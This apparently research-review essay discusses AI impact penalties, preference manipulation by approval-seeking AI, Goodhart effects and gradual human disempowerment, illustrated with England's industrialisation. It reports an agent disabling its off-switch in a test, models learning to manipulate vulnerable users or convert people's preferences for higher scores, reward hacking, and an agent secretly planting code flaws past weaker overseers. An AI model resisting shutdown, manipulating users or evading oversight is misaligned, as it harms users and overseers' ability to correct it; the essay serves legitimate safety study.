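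*Attainable utility preservation* counts gains as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent its main goal and a set of extra goals, which could be random. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the best score the agent could expect on that goal after taking action a:

score(a) = reward(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

An action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve on many unrelated goals is probably drastic. In the box test, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. But in these experiments, the agent never reached its main goal if λ was above 1. Reaching that goal ended the episode, which reduced the agent's prospects on every extra goal to zero. The resulting penalty of λ was larger than the reward of 1.

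Turner and colleagues penalised an AI for becoming more capable as well as less capable. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. In their test with an off-switch, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch. The version that also counted gains, and compared its actions with inaction at each step, left the switch alone and passed all four of their other tests. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference hinders desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

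This drawback matters a lot for industrialisation, which gave people far more power to do almost anything. A penalty on losses would mostly not apply to that increase, but under a penalty on all changes in ability, it could count as the largest impact in history if the AI controlled the new machines.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers can also keep an AI's *behaviour* familiar without restricting the outcomes. One method is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, an AI safety institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a reference distribution of actions, for example the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, instead of searching for the best possible action.

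This limits the expected harm. An action that makes up 1% of the reference distribution can make up at most 10% of the top tenth, so the quantiliser is at most ten times as likely to take it as a person would be. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of copying the person, even if the designers failed to foresee it. The limit weakens quickly over many decisions. After three choices from the top tenth, the possible increase is a thousandfold. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that picking unusually good strategies less often reduces the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

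The other method penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

score(P) = expected reward − λ × KL(P‖P₀)

Here P₀ is the reference behaviour and P is the AI's new behaviour. If the AI always follows one plan, and the reference behaviour includes that plan with probability p, the penalty is λ × ln(1/p). The penalty is 13.8λ for a plan that one person in a million would try, and only twice that for a plan that one in a trillion would try. The AI can therefore still choose an unusual plan if the reward is high enough, but never one that has zero probability under the reference behaviour.

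Developers widely use this method to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself while they train it with rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that a model trained only to maximise reward collapses into a narrow set of outputs. With the penalty, training works like Bayesian updating, where the earlier version is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence.

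A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would probably have allowed industrialisation. People reached a very unfamiliar world through fairly ordinary actions, such as improving a pump, investing a profit or moving for better pay. If behaviour is compared with what inventors and investors in 1750 might do, building a better engine would have been allowed. The penalty would have blocked plans that nobody at the time could have thought of, such as mass-producing antibiotics. An AI limited in this way might have brought the modern world a little sooner, but not all at once.

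The safety of this method depends on the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the reference is a model that *predicts* what a trusted person would do. In a new situation, a cautious predictor must give some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones, and an agent can exploit this while incurring only a small penalty. The proof concerns agents more advanced than those of 2024, though an experiment with a language model gave it some support. A world far from familiar conditions would contain many new situations, so the penalty would be least reliable in the kind of world it is supposed to guard against.

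### Where does this work stand in 2026?

Much of the research has since moved from grid worlds to language models that act through software tools. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned an older set of grid-world tests, including the box test, into text and gave them to four models released in 2025, without telling the models the goals. In the box test, all four scored 6 to 10 points lower on a hidden safety measure than on the visible reward, out of a maximum of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao do not consider this gap large. The gap was much wider in other tests, and training smaller models on the visible reward widened it further.

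According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects when evaluating models, not training them. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much an agent will give up to avoid killing animals, which is in effect the λ that the model already applies to one kind of harm. *CASEL* (2026) directs extra checks towards actions that are risky and hard to reverse. In a simulation, this led to about half as many severe side effects as checking the actions the agent was least sure about.

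Some AI designs still penalise unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with systems that write many answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model is accurate only for typical answers, so the paper's method lowers the scores of unusual ones.

The closest successor to attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. An agent proposes several actions, and a group of weaker overseers rates each one. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's rating of an action differs from its rating of a safe default, and the system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λΔ. Nobody has to guess the right λ in advance, because the system adjusts it after every decision:

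new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the chosen action turned out harmful and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α if the default action is always harmless.

The test used 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the agent was secretly told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the code, and the least thorough solution served as the safe default.

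| Rule for choosing a solution | Contained a planted flaw | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm closely followed the target, but at the 5% target, the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without a penalty. In a text adventure game, however, the system reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

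The method learns from mistakes that soon come to light, so it suits software better than historical transformations. The worst harm in England's mill towns came decades before most of the benefits. A λ adjusted in this way would probably have risen early and slowed the changes that later made people richer. Overman and Bayati also say their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

### A calculation for England

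The English population figures show how much the choice of formula matters. To put different features on one scale, divide each one's distance outside its earlier range by the width of that range. Life expectancy is now about 82 years, which is 42 years above a range that was ten years wide, so its distance is 4.2. Births per woman are about 2.5 below a range two births wide, a distance of 1.3. The share of people living in towns is 62 percentage points above a range 12 points wide, a distance of 5.2. The total straight-line distance is

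√(4.2² + 1.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 6.8

England in 1750 was still inside all three ranges, so its distance is zero.

The calculation also needs a measure of value, for which there is no data. If life in the England of 1750 is worth 0 points a year and life in modern England 100, then with a penalty on distance from the old range, modern England scores 100 − 6.8λ, which is below zero once λ exceeds about 15. If modern England were worth only 50 points, this threshold would halve. Overman and Bayati prove more generally that an agent always chooses the default once λ exceeds the largest ratio of extra usefulness to penalty.

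At a λ of 15, a move one range-width away from familiar conditions, such as raising life expectancy from 40 to 50, has to bring at least 15% of the total gain since 1750 to be worthwhile. A designer who had seen only the world of 1750 might have found that threshold reasonable.

The threshold changes a great deal with the design of the penalty.

| What the penalty counts | Distance of modern England | λ above which 1750 scores higher |
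|---|---|---|
| All change from the earlier range | 6.8 | 15 |
| The same, with income added | 19 | 5 |
| Difference from inaction, if people would have industrialised anyway | 0 | none |
| Difference from inaction, if England would have stood still | 6.8 | 15 |
| The same, but with inaction compared year by year | 6.8, paid once | 1,500 |
| Losses only, if town growth and fewer births are losses | 5.3 | 19 |
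| Losses only, if fewer births are the only loss | 1.3 | 80 |
| Losses only, if people could return to all the old levels | 0 | none |

Historians don't agree on a range for income before 1750, so the second row uses an assumed range of 5 to 10, where today's level is 100. Today's income is then 18 range-widths above that range, which is more than the other three features combined. Adding this one plausible feature makes the penalty about three times as strict.

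With an inaction baseline, the result depends on what people would have done without the AI. If they would have industrialised anyway, modern England is the baseline and gets no penalty at any λ. Suppose instead that the AI only brought a rise in life expectancy forward by ten years. At the twentieth century's pace of about three years per decade, life expectancy would be 0.3 range-widths from the baseline, and the penalty would be 4.5 points a year at a λ of 15.

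When the AI compares itself with inaction year by year, it incurs a penalty for each change only once but keeps the benefits. Under the table's assumptions, the gains last 100 years and England moves in a straight line from the old state to the new one, so the AI weighs a gain of 10,000 points against a single penalty of 6.8λ.

A penalty on losses only requires someone to decide what England lost. Longer lives are clearly a gain. The growth of towns is a loss to people who valued village life, and smaller families are a loss to people who wanted many children. Strict relative reachability instead depends on whether England could still return to the old levels. It probably could, since people could leave the towns and have more children, though it might take generations. These features don't include permanent losses such as extinct species and burnt coal.

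An AI could also aim for a mix of 1750 and today. Suppose that 70 of the 100 points come from longer lives. At a λ of 15, a country with modern life expectancy but the old villages and large families scores 70 − 15 × 4.2 = 7, while modern England scores about −2. The AI would therefore aim for modern medicine without the cities. But if each woman had five children and nearly all of them survived, the population would grow about 2.4-fold every generation. The penalty would not include this growth, because population size is not one of its features.

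### Limiting an AI is different from limiting a society

A distance penalty is part of one AI's objective, but the historical objection depends on reading it as a restriction on what a society may become. An AI that penalised only its own effects would have left James Watt alone, along with the couples who began to have fewer children after 1877, because the penalty would not have applied to their actions.

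The objection is therefore strongest against a powerful AI that is penalised for distance from a fixed starting state, because it can reduce its penalty by stopping people from changing the world. The objection is much weaker against stepwise inaction baselines and penalties on unfamiliar behaviour, because people could still have industrialised under those designs, losing only the help that a less restricted AI could have given.

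An AI that understood germs in 1750 could have helped greatly by telling people to boil their water, but a strict penalty on unfamiliar outcomes might have kept it silent until English doctors worked this out for themselves more than a century later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the same trade-off in general terms in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The right degree of constraint can still make the result better than having no AI, but they accept that constraint also limits how much good an AI can do.

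A penalty on an AI's own power might give up less of that help. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, not other people's. An AI that explained vaccination and left the work to doctors might hardly change its own abilities, while one that built and ran vaccine factories itself would change them greatly. The penalty would therefore favour an AI that informs people over one that takes charge. But it might miss some harms, since an AI could give people a dangerous recipe without becoming more powerful itself.

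The difference between limiting an AI and limiting a society would shrink if AI systems did most of a country's research and production. Restricting those systems would then slow the whole society, even if nobody intended it to.

### Would a good penalty be enough?

Some alignment researchers doubt that impact penalties will help much, even with a better baseline. A penalty can discourage an AI from making large changes, but it gives the AI no information about what people want. It may also be hard to find a λ that prevents disasters and still allows useful work, as the inactive agents in SafeLife show. And an AI that predicts consequences badly could have an enormous effect that its penalty does not capture.

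A penalty takes extra computing power, programming and training time, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to leave it out. If several developers have powerful systems, one of them could undo the caution of all the others by setting λ too low.

Penalties may also fail to prevent gradual harm. Many AI systems could each make small, acceptable changes that together leave people with little understanding of their world or control over it. England's mill towns grew in a similar way, since no single mill or family moved the country far from familiar conditions.

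The most basic doubt is whether AI should aim for low impact at all. That aim makes sense if people can already build an AI that would transform the world, have decided not to, and mainly fear doing it by accident. But if the world is already changing quickly, people may need AI to help them negotiate agreements, reform institutions and manage new dangers, all of which involve large effects. Manchester in 1840, for example, was growing fast and needed sewers, and an AI built to avoid large effects would have been slow to recommend digging up every street.

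## What happens if an AI aims at later approval instead?

Designers could replace the distance penalty with a rule that lets an AI bring about any outcome, however unfamiliar, that people will later approve of. In 1750 this rule would have permitted both antibiotics and railways. But an AI that can transform a society can probably also change what its members approve of, and that may be easier than giving them something better.

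### When the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she orders fast food and tells the assistant to ignore her earlier request. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. In that case, Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

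Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function R scores the result. A *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds the person's "cognitive state", θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how that person judges things. The AI's action now influences both the world and the person:

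P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times. The AI's total score is the sum of R_θ(s, a, next s) over all steps, and the designer has to decide which θ to use. If one plan is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have, the choice of θ doesn't matter. Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous" when no such plan exists.

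### How an AI can score by changing the judge

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates a day of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each further day at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original view.

To compare this with real help, add a third option, an honest news digest. Suppose the original Bob rates it at 30 a day, the converted Bob is indifferent to it, and both rate doing nothing at 0. The scores over ten days are:

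| Whose preferences count | Digest every day | Conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 300 | −1,000 |
| Bob's on each day | 300 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 1,000 |

The middle row gives 800 because the original Bob scores the first day at −100 and the converted Bob scores the other nine at 100 each. Only the digest improves Bob's life by the standard he began with, but under two of the three rules the AI does better by converting him. The rule in the bottom row, which is closest to later approval, favours conversion even if the AI has only one day, because the Bob who judges the result is the one the AI has just created.

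The scores alone may not distinguish manipulation from teaching. Most people would say that this AI has wronged Bob, but the same scores would fit a student who dreads a course and comes to love the subject. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics describes a different situation.

### Whose approval should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

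| Objective | Preferences used as the standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
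| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, ignoring all later steps | Makes the AI less capable and still allows some manipulation |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

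Some of these resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences looks safer because the AI gains nothing by winning them over, but it can tie the AI to views that people later abandon. An AI that took its standard from Malthus's generation would have gone on treating contraception as a vice long after most people had stopped. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

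Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a person converted to the second cannot return to the first. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward will convert the person if it plans far enough ahead and the converted person's average score is higher than any the AI could achieve without conversion. This holds however strongly the person objects at first, because the objection lowers the total reward only once, while the gains continue. But an AI that plans only a short way ahead can miss later harm. For example, clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account.

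ParetoUD is their own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the AI's plan at least as highly as inaction:

expected score(plan; θ) ≥ expected score(inaction; θ), for every θ

The AI picks a passing plan that no other passing plan beats for one θ without doing worse for another. In the original Bob example, only inaction passes. Ten days of the digest would pass too, but it would fail if the converted Bob disliked it even slightly, although he might never exist. The test adds up scores over the whole period, so good days can offset bad ones. Two days of conspiracy theories and eight of the digest would pass, because the original Bob scores them at 8 × 30 − 2 × 100 = 40.

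Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a whole society. In England, ParetoUD would probably have let an AI help children survive, which parents wanted both before and after their preferences changed. But it would have stopped the AI from promoting small families if even one set of preferences in the population ranked promoting them below doing nothing.

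They conclude that designers must either limit an AI to help that nobody could object to, so that it does very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a complete theory of how to do it.

### Approval as one condition among several

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They think AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, the AI improves a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

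- **Inner coherence.** The AI should not set a person's short-term wants against their goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back with their final preferences, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI should not increase factual errors that shape what the person wants.
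- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

They call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which separated permissible preference change from outright manipulation. Reflective endorsement has the form D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's final preferences, D measures dissatisfaction and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

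The converted Bob would easily pass this test, so the other constraints have to protect him. Epistemic integrity would protect him because the conspiracy theories are false, but Kanwal and Tran apply it only to errors of fact, not to moral disagreement. An AI could persuade people to care less about privacy without telling them anything untrue, and they might endorse the result.

Only bounded influence clearly limits that kind of persuasion. It works like a distance penalty on preferences but sets a hard limit, and it raises the same question about the baseline. After the trial of 1877, many English couples changed their minds about family size within a few years. An AI with a tight limit on the speed of change might have had to avoid discussing the trial. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing against no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences are already developing towards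 addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they have not tested the scheme.

### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

If an AI is to respect some changes of mind and ignore others, someone has to tell them apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who discover what they wanted all along from people whose values really change. An AI could help the first group by working out what they would want after more thought. What it should do for the second group is much less clear, since they may have no single set of underlying preferences to find.

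*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these changes apart by looking only at people's choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

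Some participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. An AI should follow their later answers if they were working out what they really thought, but their earlier ones if they were tired and taking a shortcut. Both explanations predict the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. The study covers days rather than generations, but it shows that people's judgments can depend on when they are asked, even if nobody has tried to influence them.

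### What happens in real conversations with AI?

The best evidence on how ordinary use of AI affects people's judgments comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the AI would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

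These ratings measure the *potential* for harm. Value judgments count as severe, for example, when a user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

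About 2% of conversations had some potential to distort value judgments. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could still have confused mild with moderate. Users usually asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed them. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

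Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. They found no confirmed distortion of values in this sample, but this is weak reassurance, because someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about.

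They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. An AI judged by later approval would therefore learn to avoid messages that users come to regret, but not to avoid encouraging false beliefs.

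These conversations can't show what users would have believed without Claude, so experiments give stronger evidence that AI can change the standard people judge by. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, whichever the researchers intended, and the shift persisted for 14 days. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that using relationship-seeking AI can increase people's demand for AI companionship later.

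AI systems can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average approval rate could easily hide the manipulation.

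### Who shaped the verdict in the past?

Powerful people also influenced how later generations judged industrial society. Factory owners fined workers for arriving late, and people who grew up with factory hours came to see punctuality as a virtue. Advertisers taught families to want what the factories made, and governments decided what children learned at school. Much of this influence was deliberate, and some of it was benign. Kanwal and Tran note that societies still try to shape preferences through moral education and campaigns against smoking.

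But no single actor in Britain controlled both the outcome and how people later judged it. A mill owner could make workers punctual but could not stop them from reading a radical newspaper or joining a union once unions were legal. The state prosecuted Bradlaugh and Besant for publishing a book on birth control, and the trial spread the idea of smaller families. The state also fined parents who refused vaccination, but eventually gave way. The Soviet government came closer, since it ran the collective farms, the newspapers and the schools, and it denied the famine. Even so, survivors remembered the famine, and historians later condemned the policy.

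An AI that aims at later approval combines the two roles. It changes people's circumstances, talks to them about the change, and is scored on what they then think. It can do this without dominating a whole society. Alice's assistant needs to influence only Alice, even if a thousand companies offer rival assistants.

### Can safeguards keep the judge independent?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape people's preferences, the less their purchases or engagement show that it is doing them good. Powerful systems should therefore meet stricter requirements. People should know about the influence, be able to challenge and reverse it, and have their well-being measured independently. Independent measures of well-being work best for benefits that people wanted all along. For example, honest records would still show a child's death even if an AI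 persuaded the parents to accept it, but death rates can't settle whether small families are better than large ones.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training AI on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and having it check in with users periodically. They tested whether a standard model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, already discourages answers that undermine users' judgment. On 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers, selecting the answers this model preferred did not substantially change the share that undermined users' judgment.

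Longer-term feedback would catch more regret, but if it relies on users' opinions, it also gives the AI more time to change those opinions. Sharma and colleagues also propose that an AI could remember each user's values. That would make sudden shifts in those values easier to notice, but it could hold people to views they have good reason to abandon. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

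Updating the AI on what people want may not help either. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who has already changed may ask to stay that way, as the converted Bob would. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in recommender systems, whose suggestions shape the data that developers later use to train them. A right to reverse the change has the same weakness, since the converted Bob would not use it.

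One remedy would be to let people who had never used the AI judge its effects. They could recognise that Bob had been misled. But if the AI had helped its users reach a real moral insight, the outsiders might condemn that too, the way many people in 1870 would have condemned a couple who chose to have two children.

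## How does change driven by AI differ from the historical cases?

Past technological changes can guide decisions about AI only if change driven by AI would resemble them. Every technology differs from earlier ones, so a difference alone proves little. Some differences would *weaken* the precedent, so that past successes count for less. Others would *defeat* it, either because AI would remove whatever made the earlier changes turn out well, or because no historical record could contain the outcome that people fear.

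### The case that AI is like earlier technologies

The precedent holds best if AI is a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build it into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

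Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improved its results on old records but didn't help it catch sepsis in new patients.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects even if AI itself advanced quickly. The rapid progress in mathematics and programming since then does not refute their view, but it makes the view depend heavily on slow adoption. Their main adoption figures date from August 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. At that time, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

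*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually without being continuous with earlier ones. This seems right, because a change could take forty years and still end with people having no part in running the economy.

More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to supervising machines. They call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, so the precedent may hold only if people work to keep that control.

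### Choosing the highest score

England in 1900 was the result of millions of people's choices about jobs, machines and children. They could see how earlier choices had turned out, and no one chose the overall result. A powerful AI could instead search an enormous number of plans and choose the one with the highest proxy score. Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about this, and a simple calculation shows how much the type of error in the proxy matters.

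Write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected true value of an option with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If the two variances are equal, half of the excess is real, so an option that scores 6 points above average is really about 3 points better. Options chosen by the proxy turn out less good than their scores suggest, but selecting more strongly for high scores still brings better results.

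If the true value V is still normal with a variance of 1, but the error X has a heavy tail where the chance of an error larger than x is 1 in x², then one option in 100 has an error above 10 and one in a million has one above 1,000. Among options that score above a high threshold t, the average true value is roughly 2/t, so it falls as the threshold rises.

| Options kept | Normal errors: average score | Normal errors: true value | Heavy-tailed errors: average score | Heavy-tailed errors: true value |
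|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 63 | 0.06 |
| Top 1 in a million | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The average true value before any selection is zero. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, because true values that high practically never occur. Picking the highest-scoring of a million options is then hardly better than picking one at random.

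*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of true value, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is very light, as with a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Both results assume that error and true value are independent.

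Heavy-tailed errors can also make a KL penalty, which is supposed to keep an AI's behaviour familiar, ineffective. Suppose that, with the heavy-tailed errors from the table, an AI raises the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Its average score goes up by at least 10 points, because 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, since the AI behaves normally almost all the time. The AI can therefore raise its score a lot with almost no penalty, while the true value of what it does barely changes.

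Kwa and colleagues examined two of the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, to find out which kind of error is more realistic. They had one model score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for strings of text that would score unusually high, but found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors had light tails, though both models were small. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and value are independent in practice, and they think future scoring systems could have heavy-tailed errors.

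A defender of the precedent can reply that proxies also drove past change. Mill owners pursued profit, and competition ruined many who pursued it less keenly. Profit was a poor measure of what people wanted, but people partly corrected its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point to garment factories, meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs of their carelessness. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* attributes the fall in working hours partly to political parties that gained support once workers could vote.

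This reply shows that a society can survive the pursuit of a bad proxy. Survival depended partly on the voters and inspectors who corrected the mill owners, because they were not themselves trying to maximise mill profits. It also depended on selection being weak by the standards of the table, since each owner chose from a short list of existing machines.

The difference therefore weakens the precedent, but the precedent still applies if people use AI as many separate tools under rules they can change. It doesn't apply to a single system that pursues one proxy across a whole society and that nobody can overrule. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

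They are probably right about errors this crude. But a proxy can work well in every ordinary test and fail only when a system searches a million options, so a good record on small jobs is weaker evidence about how it will do on very large ones.

### Would institutions still need people?

Employers and governments corrected some of the failures of industrialisation because they depended on the people those failures harmed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end this dependence, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

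Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. A calculator can multiply, but someone still has to know what to multiply. AI could take over that part as well. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. If AI replaced their work, people who no longer earned wages would also lose most of their influence as customers.

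Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is partly why states extended schooling and political rights. They compare a future state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income. Rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to listen to them. If machines also did the work of the police and army, a government would no longer have to worry about its own forces refusing orders.

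Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas have needed living people to spread them. A belief that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI and sharing out the money, would make everyone depend on the state just as it stops needing them. Companies can also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to resist.

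People might not object until late in the process. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. People could also become richer while losing any real say over what the economy produces. A survey taken while incomes were rising might find strong approval of AI, but it would be poor evidence of what came next.

However, institutions that need people do not always treat them well. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, and that dependence gave them a reason to keep those people enslaved. Modern governments, by contrast, pay pensions to people who no longer work. Political power may therefore matter more than usefulness in determining how institutions treat people.

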